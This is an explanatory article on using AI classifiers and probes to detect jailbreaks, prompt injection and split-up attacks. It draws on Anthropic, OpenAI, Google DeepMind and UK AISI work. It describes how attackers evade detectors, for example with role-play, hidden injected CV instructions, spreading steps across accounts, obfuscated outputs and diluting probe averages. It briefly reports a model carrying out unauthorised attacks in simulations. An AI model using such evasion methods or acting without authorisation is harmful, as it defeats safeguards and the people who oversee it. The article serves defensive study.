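# Using AI to detect jailbreaks, hidden instructions and split-up attacks on AI systems

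## How AI systems are attacked and what a detector does

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks. Developers also increasingly deploy the models as agents, which run in a loop, call tools such as a web browser or an email account, and take in whatever the tools return. People attack these systems to get what the developer is trying to withhold, or to make an agent act against the person it works for. A detector is any AI component that judges whether an input, an output or a longer sequence is part of such an attack. It may be a separate model, a small component added to the attacked model, or the attacked model itself.

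### Three kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a university's study assistant may be told not to give out the answers to a problem set. It refuses when a student asks for them, but complies when the student rewords the request, asking it to play a retired professor reading his answer key aloud. *Explained*, a newspaper guide by Kumari, lists role-play alongside coded language, odd spellings, translation and slow steering over several exchanges. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, because anyone pursuing a serious harmful project has many questions to ask. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have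 each drafted scales for ranking jailbreaks by severity.

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The user is innocent and often the victim. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve him for interview.

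The title of that post refers to an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved that problem by separating commands from data, so the database doesn't run what a visitor types. A language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one stream of tokens, without that separation, and David C concludes that developers may never fully fix the vulnerability. He thinks detection can lower the risk, but that it is safer to limit what an agent can do after it reads text from an untrusted source.

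*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together accomplish a harmful goal although no single request does. Each step looks harmless, and the attacker combines the results. Suppose the study assistant may not write assessed essays. A student could ask for an outline on Monday, three pieces of evidence on Tuesday, and then help phrasing one paragraph at a time. Unlike in a jailbreak, the model might never write anything its rules forbid, so a detector that judges messages one at a time would miss the attack even if it judged each one correctly. The harm lies in the whole sequence of steps, called the attack chain, which may run across several conversations or accounts.

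### Why a model that refuses still needs detectors

Training a model to refuse stops most people who simply ask for harmful content, but it does much less against people who deliberately try to get around it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced a set of detectors trained from a written policy, also measured how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted attacks without them. Anthropic's researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts, many modelled on the most effective attacks then known, and the model blocked 14%. That figure doesn't describe ordinary use, but a safeguard has to withstand strong attacks like these.

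According to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's survey of industry practice, current safety training methods change a model's surface behaviour but leave the underlying capability in place. A model that declines a blunt request may therefore comply when someone rewords it, splits it into steps or sets it in another context. Developers can train against each new wording as they find it, but if they do this too much, the model starts to decline legitimate medical questions.

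Refusal training has improved since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refuses 91.5% of the requests in an internal set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's tests differ from Anthropic's, so 14%, 59% and 91.5% don't form a single trend. Still, an attacker can try again. If each new wording had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, an attacker who tried twelve would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a request that the model fails to refuse doesn't always yield anything useful. But the arithmetic shows why OpenAI still puts classifiers around Astra and uses other systems to look for misuse afterward.

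The first reason to use AI as that extra layer is volume. Human reviewers may judge ambiguous cases better, but they are slow, and no company could employ enough of them to read every conversation. A detector can read everything, sometimes with very little extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A small classifier attached to that model's internal state needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate language model over the same token takes about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

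AI detectors also handle context that keyword filters miss. Anthropic's policy allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A filter that blocked the phrase "mustard gas" would stop a history student writing about the First World War, but would let through a chemist who asked for the recipe without using the phrase. David C makes the same complaint about filters for known injection phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase them.

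Developers can also respond quickly to a new attack by adding it to the written policy, generating fresh examples and retraining the detector, without changing the model it protects. This helps only against attacks they know about, but attackers tend to reveal theirs while developing them, because they have to experiment and their failed attempts leave traces. Anthropic proposes watching for users who repeatedly set off its detectors, and David C recommends looking for failed tool calls as an early sign of an injection attempt. Unlike people outside the company, the defender can also read the model's internal state.

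Together, these points strongly support running detectors. How much a detector helps depends on its type, how much of an attack it receives, and how often it is wrong.

### Four kinds of detector

The model's own refusal counts as a detector here, since the model has to recognise a harmful request to decline it. It needs no extra components, but the same network is both the detector and the target, so a prompt that gets the model to comply with a harmful request also defeats the detector.

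A prompted classifier is a general language model whose prompt describes what to look for and asks for a verdict. The prompt can simply ask whether a text contains harmful content, yes or no, and the Forum's survey cites work in which a prompt of that kind achieved high accuracy. Developers can set up such a classifier quickly and change it by editing a few sentences. However, every verdict requires running a language model, which adds expense and delay. A smaller model is cheaper but tends to be less accurate.

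A trained classifier is a detector whose weights a developer has fitted to labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. It takes longer to build than a prompted classifier because someone has to assemble the examples, but it is usually faster and cheaper to run, and it can check a response while the protected model is still writing it. Some companies release trained classifiers, called guard models, for others to use. One example is Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters.

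Some detectors now combine training and prompting. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable models that OpenAI trained for classification but that read the policy as text each time they make a judgement, so a developer can change the rules without retraining them. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that the computing power the new models need and the delay they add can rule out running them on all traffic.

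A probe is a very small classifier that reads the internal activations of the protected model, the long lists of numbers that the model computes on the way to each token. In its simplest form it is a single weighted sum:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts the result into a probability. The probe needs little extra computation because the protected model already computes $a_t$. It may also detect a harmful request disguised as innocent text, if the model's activations reflect what the text is about.

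A developer generally has to retrain a probe for each new version of the model, and the probe may generalise badly to examples unlike those in its training data. The developer also has to choose how to combine thousands of per-token scores into one verdict. Taking the highest score makes the probe prone to false alarms, while averaging over a long response can make it miss a short harmful passage. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe nearly matched a much larger trained classifier at catching jailbreaks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

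Detectors that use little compute are rarely the accurate ones, so developers often arrange detectors in a cascade. A detector that uses little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that uses more. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe screened every exchange and passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a trained classifier.

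### What a detector judges

The smallest unit a detector can judge is a single message. Checking one message is fast, and it lets a developer block a bad request before the model answers.

An exchange is a user's message together with the model's reply. A detector should judge the two together because a reply in agreed code words may look harmless to a detector that wasn't given the agreement. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system that checked inputs and outputs separately with one that judged outputs in the context of their inputs. Red-teamers, who are authorised to break a system in order to measure and improve it, found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries to the first system and 2 in about 226,000 queries to the second, which is roughly half the rate. The second rate is uncertain because it rests on only two weaknesses, but the drop is consistent with the benefit expected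 from judging whole exchanges.

A conversation is the full series of messages, including an agent's tool calls and their results. It is the smallest unit in which a detector can see a decomposition attack, and only if the attacker stays in one conversation. However, Pramod and colleagues cite research in which agent monitors often did better when shown less of the record, presumably because routine steps made the revealing ones harder to notice.

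Monitoring can also cover all of an account's conversations. A user who sets off a detector once may be curious or unlucky, but one who does so every day with small variations is probably testing it. OpenAI gives its monitoring systems a wider view of the accounts it considers higher risk, and has Astra refuse a broader range of requests from them. Some attackers spread the steps among several identities, so catching them requires looking across many accounts at once. The Forum's survey lists this tactic as a way around prompted classifiers, along with splitting a task into harmless substeps. To look across accounts, a company has to keep logs and link them, which reduces the privacy of everyone else who uses the service.

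### Measuring errors

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so a reviewer can use it to judge how much to trust a flag.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the harmful result despite the safeguards. It measures the whole system, so it can differ from the share of attacks that the detector misses. A missed attack can still fail because the model refuses or because the disguise degrades its answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that one evasion technique cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. An attack can also succeed if the detector flags it too late. In one of the test cases that Pramod and colleagues describe, an agent completes the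 theft by emailing stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 counts as a detection under the usual scoring, although the attacker already has the data.

Most detectors produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests. Plotting the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve that runs from 0% on both, where the detector flags nothing, to 100% on both, where it flags everything. A better detector catches more attacks at the same false positive rate, but the developer still has to choose a threshold. Some developers keep a safety margin, which means they deliberately block a band of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through.

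A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate that goes with it. Pramod and colleagues report the share of attacks caught while the detector flags fewer than 10% of harmless records. That limit is reasonable for comparing detectors on a benchmark but too high for a commercial service, where flagging 10% of ten million harmless exchanges a day would produce a million false alarms. The system that Cunningham and colleagues tested on live traffic flagged 0.05% of queries. This flag rate includes any real attacks, but it nearly equals the false positive rate if attacks are rare.

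### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are probably rare, so most of a detector's flags can be false alarms even when its false positive rate is low. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. It flags 95 of the attacks and about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges. Its precision, the share of flags that are real attacks, is 95 out of about 5,095, or under 2%.

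Reducing false positives improves precision far more than catching more attacks does. A perfect detection rate would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 3.7%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a system that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention.

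A second stage of review can raise precision. Suppose a more expensive detector, or a human reviewer, examines the 5,095 flags, clears 99% of the false ones and keeps 95% of the true ones. About 50 false flags and 90 true ones remain, so precision rises to about 64%, but five more attacks are missed.

| | Attacks flagged (of 100) | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage | 95 | about 5,000 | 1.9% |
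| Two stages, second clears 99% of false flags | about 90 | about 50 | 64% |
| Two stages, second clears 80% of false flags | about 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |

The 64% precision is based on assuming that the two stages err independently, so that a harmless exchange the first stage wrongly flags is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. This is optimistic, because a toxicologist's question that looks suspicious to one detector will often look suspicious to another, especially if both were trained on the same examples. If the second stage clears only 80% of the false flags, precision falls to 8%.

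Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores agreed less closely with those of a separate trained classifier than two such classifiers' scores agreed with each other, although all three detectors learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with a classifier also caught more attacks than either did alone. This is some evidence for mixing kinds of detector, though less agreement is still far from independence. They measured agreement on jailbreak attempts, so the result applies more to missed attacks than to false alarms.

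How much low precision matters depends on what follows a flag. If the system only declines to answer, 5,000 false flags in 10 million exchanges means that one harmless request in 2,000 fails, which many users would never notice. But suspending an account or calling the police would be indefensible when 98 of every 100 flags are wrong. Counting flags across an account can help. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a harmless user with 100 exchanges has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more, so repeated flags look like far better evidence. However, that calculation also assumes independent errors, and the toxicologist, who asks about poisons every working day, would quickly reach three flags.

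## Constitutional Classifiers, detectors trained from a written policy

One way to avoid blocking people like the toxicologist is to train a detector on examples of what it should allow as well as what it should block. Anthropic does this with Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced in early 2025 and redesigned in January 2026. It built them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

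In Anthropic's 2025 paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues point out that a person without scientific training couldn't tell which of the model's answers were wrong, and so would need a jailbreak that works reliably. Suppose making a weapon takes ten steps and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each, the rate the best red-teamer achieved against their prototype. If success on each step were independent, the attacker would get all ten answers only 0.6% of the time. In practice it isn't independent, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on the next. A universal jailbreak is the extreme case, where getting one answer means getting nearly all of them.

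### From a policy to training examples

The policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, is a plain-language list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes information about acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. Allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications.

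Sharma and colleagues turned this list into training data with a helpful-only model, a language model trained to be useful but not to refuse. They had it write requests in every category, and then harmful and harmless answers to those requests. Another language model removed any refusals. The team then created more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. These changes preserve an example's meaning, so its label stays the same. They also had the helpful-only model write new attacks from descriptions of known ones, and added harmless requests from outside contractors.

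The team could also change what the classifiers covered by changing the list. They tested one version with a policy on all four types of weapon and another with a policy on chemical weapons alone. Anthropic has since launched cybersecurity classifiers with its Claude Fable 5 model.

The allowed half of the list matters for security as well as convenience. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers trained without it stopped fewer attacks. This is probably because a classifier trained only on harmful examples of chemistry will score all chemistry as suspicious. The developer then has to raise the threshold to keep false positives down, and more attacks get through.

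Generated examples also miss some of the ways real users write, because they cover only what the policy's writers thought of and what the generating model produced. Cunningham and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers.

### Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs

The 2025 system used two trained classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier checked the user's prompt, and the output classifier checked the answer as the protected model generated it. After each token, the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off as soon as the estimate passed a threshold. Users could therefore start reading without waiting for a check at the end.

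The output classifier didn't receive the prompt, so it could miss answers in agreed code words. Sharma and colleagues tried to fix this by training the input classifier to block prompts that attempt to set up a code.

The researchers measured what each part contributed by replaying a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts. A helpful-only model, which has no safeguards, gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. This rate was low because the red-teamers had often altered their questions so much that even this model no longer gave the information they wanted. The ordinary Claude model, with its refusal training, had a only slightly lower rate of about 14%. Adding the input classifier made the largest difference, reducing the rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

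### What the 2025 tests found

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype and invited 405 people to attack it. Of these, 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours over two months (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They had to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained a jailbreak that got all ten answers, even when an answer needed only half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. When an answer needed the full detail, no participant got answers to more than six questions, even across all of their reports combined.

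However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The test showed that a very strict detector can resist skilled attackers for two months, but nobody could have sold a product that refused so many requests. One report seemed at first to show a complete success, but the team found that a fault in the surrounding software had kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the output classifier flagged it.

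The team then built a more practical version with a longer list of allowed content, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. Anthropic tested it on the 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, and the attack success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Some of these prompts resembled jailbreaks in the training data, which would have made the test too easy, so Sharma and colleagues report results for 5,681 prompts that used techniques absent from that data. The guarded system blocked about 95% of those too.

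The practical version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The team also tried three prompted classifiers built on a larger model, and all three stopped fewer attacks, refused more harmless requests and cost more to run.

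The increase in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry, so an average over all traffic understates the effect on people who ask them. The increase also depended on how much the policy covered. When the policy covered all four types of weapon, the improved classifiers had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic, more than four times the increase in refusals under the chemical weapons policy.

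In February 2025 Anthropic opened the chemical weapons version to the public for a week and challenged participants to get the model to answer eight questions. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the next two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close.

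The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. But a real attacker would have more than a week. The result is a reason for caution about the 4.4% figure, which came from testing the classifiers on a fixed set of prompts. The participants were adaptive attackers, who changed their approach each time the system blocked them.

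### Judging the answer together with the prompt

In further tests, Anthropic's researchers found two categories of attack that could get past the classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues call these reconstruction attacks and output obfuscation attacks. Both exploited the fact that one classifier checked prompts and another checked answers, but neither checked the two together.

These attacks make the model less useful to the attacker by lowering its accuracy, which fell from 74.2% to 32.3% or 49% in the results mentioned earlier. The test was GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, so guessing would score 25%. At 32.3% the model was of little use on questions this hard, but at 49% it still had about half of its advantage over guessing. Cunningham and colleagues expect that attackers could find methods that preserve more accuracy. They measured only attacks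 whose disguised answers someone could decode without the prompt, so it is unknown how much the other kind lowers accuracy.

The redesign began with an exchange classifier, which judges the model's answer in the context of the prompt. It first scores the prompt alone, as the input classifier did. Then, as the model writes, it scores the answer in small batches of tokens together with everything that came before. Cunningham and colleagues found that an ordinary input classifier could do this without special training. However, Anthropic had been using a smaller model to check outputs, and running the larger one on every answer meant the detector needed about 50% more compute than the previous version.

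### Lowering the cost with a cascade and a probe

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed by building a two-stage cascade. The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second-stage classifier on all traffic takes 100 units of compute, the cascade takes about 43, with 33 for the first stage and 10 for the second. Together with a more efficient second-stage model and other engineering improvements, the cascade cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4.

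The first stage now accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, so it was the obvious part to replace. The final version, which Anthropic calls its production-grade system, uses a probe instead. The probe needs almost no compute and passes on only about 5.5% of traffic. On the same scale, compute falls from 43 units to about 5.5, which matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

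When the probe passes an exchange on, its own score still counts. The system combines it with the score of the second-stage classifier:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Each $z$ is a raw score, before conversion to a probability, and a positive score means harm is more likely than not. Suppose the probe gives a toxicologist's question a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −3. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold at zero the model would answer. An attacker whose exchange reaches this stage has to bring down the average, which is harder than getting past one detector if the two make different mistakes.

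The exact weights probably matter little. In earlier experiments on a similar pair, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on their test data, which slightly inflated their result. Equal weights did almost as well.

The second stage of a cascade can't catch an attack that the first stage fails to pass on, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score low enough bypasses the classifier. Anthropic argues that this is difficult because a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its final output. That is plausible, but the direct evidence is still limited to tests on recorded attacks and one red-teaming campaign.

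### Training a probe on unfinished answers

The probe is harder to train because it has to classify an answer before it is complete. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but most harmful exchanges start harmlessly. For example, two exchanges might open with the same general explanation of how chemists purify compounds, after which one continues into a forbidden procedure and is labeled "harmful", while the other continues into a homework problem and is labeled "harmless". If the probe were trained to predict the label at every token, its best estimate during the shared opening would be a 50% probability of harm. Yet the opening is harmless in both cases, and a probe that gave it 50% would be close to interrupting many ordinary conversations.

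Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to deal with this. One is to smooth the scores. If $z_t$ is the probe's raw score at token $t$, they replace it with the average over the last $M$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

They used $M = 16$. If a single odd token scores 10 and the fifteen before it each score −4, the average is about −3.1, so the probe doesn't raise an alarm. A harmful passage tends to score high for many tokens in a row, which raises the average. When the probe is in use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, so that it stores one number rather than sixteen.

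The other change is to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. They give most weight to the places where the probe's score is highest:

$$L = \sum_{t=M}^{T} v_t\,\ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad v_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{s=M}^{T}\exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}$$

Here $T$ is the length of the exchange, and $y$ is 1 if the exchange is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The function $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label. The weights $v_t$ come from the softmax, which turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for higher scores. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

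For example, suppose a probe scores 100 positions in an exchange, giving −4 to the first 90 and 3 to the last 10. Those scores are right if the exchange turns harmful at the end, but the last 10 are a false alarm if the exchange is harmless.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with the harm at the end | 3.6 | 0.08 |
| Harmless throughout | 0.32 | 3.0 |

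With equal weights, training would penalise the correct scores about eleven times as heavily as the false alarm. The softmax weights reverse this. Each position in the opening gets about a thousandth of the weight of a position at the end, so scoring a harmless opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. A confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, which is appropriate because a single flag can block the rest of an answer. The probe also can't reduce its loss by giving low scores to everything. If it scored a harmful exchange at −4 throughout, all the weights would be equal and the loss would be about 4.

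The 2025 output classifier had the same problem. Sharma and colleagues handled it by gradually switching during training from each token's own estimate to the highest estimate so far. Cunningham and colleagues tried that method on their probe, but the softmax version let fewer attacks through.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not in the training data. With both changes, and with activations from every layer of the model, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Removing either change made the result worse, and removing both made it worst. These were recorded attacks on earlier systems, so nobody had designed them to deceive a probe. The researchers also cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so it is unclear how the probe performs on much longer inputs.

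### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by having red-teamers attack each one. They counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The vulnerability discovery rate is the number of these vulnerabilities divided by the number of attempts, so a lower rate is better. Anthropic's summary calls this a "detection rate", but it does not measure the share of attacks that a detector flags.

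The table gives their results. The 95% intervals, which are not from the paper, assume that discoveries follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts (95% interval) | Cost relative to separate classifiers | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 100% | 0.073% |
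| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a thirtieth of the computation of separate input and output classifiers. This is the clearest result, because uncertainty about red-teaming doesn't affect it.

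The evidence on security is much weaker. The final system's vulnerability rate is about a quarter of the oldest one's, but the intervals overlap over most of their range. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and the 14 vulnerabilities fell at random across the 893,000 attempts on both, the final system would have one or none about 15% of the time. The difference is therefore encouraging but not convincing.

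Even these intervals are probably too narrow. They are calculated as if every attempt were independent, but a red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea. The number and skill of the people who tried to break each system may matter more than the number of messages they sent.

The tests also used different models. The oldest system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers the old questions with their marking schemes for practice. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The practice material and larger prize should have led to more discoveries, but the lower payments for partial success may have discouraged some reports. It's hard to say which effect was larger.

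The time red-teamers needed doesn't settle the matter either. Four attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions at half the usual detail, after an average of 27 hours. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The one vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours to find and didn't produce answers to all eight questions. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took an average of 33 hours to find.

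How much refusals fell depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% from 2025, but the 2025 figure came from a small sample and a different policy. The researchers' recent version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade both refused slightly less than the final system. All four systems refuse fewer than one request in a thousand, compared with 44% for the first prototype.

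### How much effort an expert needs

A bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that other people find. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that produced answers as detailed as those of a model without safeguards. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. For the final system, the paper reports only that the red-teamers in its own tests found no universal jailbreak, so outside experts may well be able to find one there too.

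According to Anthropic, two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also tested several versions of these detectors on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found vulnerabilities before and after release. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported in February 2026 that an automated attack had succeeded against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Developing the attack triggered many flags, so the institute recommends monitoring batches of interactions. Constitutional Classifiers score each exchange separately, so they don't become stricter with an account after blocking its earlier attempts.

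UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak in two leading systems released six months apart. The older system took 10 minutes to break using a vulnerability that was already public, while the newer one took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. The institute attributes such progress to added layers of protection, including real-time monitors such as Constitutional Classifiers. Yet it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

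In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's testing team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". The 40-fold increase compares only two systems, too few to show a trend, and the starting point was low because a known attack happened to work. Times also vary widely within a single model, and Davies describes one that took about 5 hours to break on biological misuse but about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours. He attributes the differences mainly to how much each developer has invested in safeguards. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

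Experts who break safeguards for a living needed seven hours of work, which isn't much for someone planning a serious attack, but AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The classifiers are therefore most effective against the people Anthropic designed them to stop, who lack expertise and need the model to supply it. They are less effective against a skilled team, although such a team may also need the model's help less.

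In 2026, AISI tested a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released in April. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes its safeguards as OpenAI's strongest so far. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. The model Davies described took only 10 minutes to jailbreak on subjects other than biology, so developers may have begun to protect cybersecurity more seriously, though the two tests used different models and different questions.

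None of the post titles on UK AISI's research blog, which run to November 2026, mentions a newer measurement of how long a person needs to get past a model's safeguards. The September post on GPT-6 Astra instead covers attacks that the model carried out in simulations without authorisation.

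## Training compared with prompting in Google's detectors for Gemini

In a 2025 comparison by Anthropic, its trained classifiers did better than its prompted ones on every measure. Google DeepMind got a much closer result when it looked for ways to stop people using its Gemini models for cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared small trained probes with general Gemini models prompted to do the same job. The two stronger prompted models made slightly fewer errors than the probe the team chose, but cost over 10,000 times as much to run. A cascade combining a probe with a prompted model did best, although the uncertainty is wide.

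### Why cyber misuse is hard to detect

Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their subject because harmful requests closely resemble defensive ones, which are common and valuable, and ordinary coding requests, which are even more common. A company's security staff need to know how attacks work in order to stop them, and a program that scans a network for weaknesses looks much the same whoever wants it. By contrast, few people have an innocent reason to ask how to scale up production of a nerve agent.

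They therefore tested several kinds of harmless prompt. Some were ordinary coding requests. Others were "hard negatives", which look like attacks but aren't, such as a request to explain how intruders exploited a software flaw in the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit agency. The hard negatives included conversations that discuss security over several messages without becoming malicious. The team also made harmless prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens by surrounding coding questions with the contents of entire software projects.

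The attacks included short requests labelled by security experts, conversations that begin innocently and escalate, and harmful requests placed inside very long inputs. The team also applied known jailbreaks to the short attacks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attacks as a form of automated red-teaming. Rewriting can make a harmful request harmless, so an attack counted as a success only if another model found that the answer was still harmful.

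The team trained the probes on only 3,175 examples, including 41 multi-turn attacks. It set each probe's threshold using short prompts, and none of the harmless ones were about coding. It then tested the probes on coding prompts, and on long inputs, jailbreaks and red-teaming that had no counterpart in the training data. The results therefore show how well a detector handles traffic unlike its training data, which any deployed detector will encounter.

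### Why averaging fails on long inputs

The simplest probe in the comparison scores every token and takes the average:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w^\top a_t$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the prompt, and $a_t$ and $w$ are the activations and learned weights, as before.

Suppose a probe flags a prompt when its average token score is above zero, and each token of a harmful request scores 5 while every other token scores −1. A 40-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens averages 2, so the probe flags it. If an attacker puts the same 20 tokens in a 2,000-token prompt, the average is (100 − 1,980)/2,000 = −0.94, and the probe misses the attack. A probe that used the maximum score would flag both prompts, because the maximum is 5 in each.

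Kramár and colleagues call their version of this idea MultiMax:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{t}\, v_h^\top y_t$$

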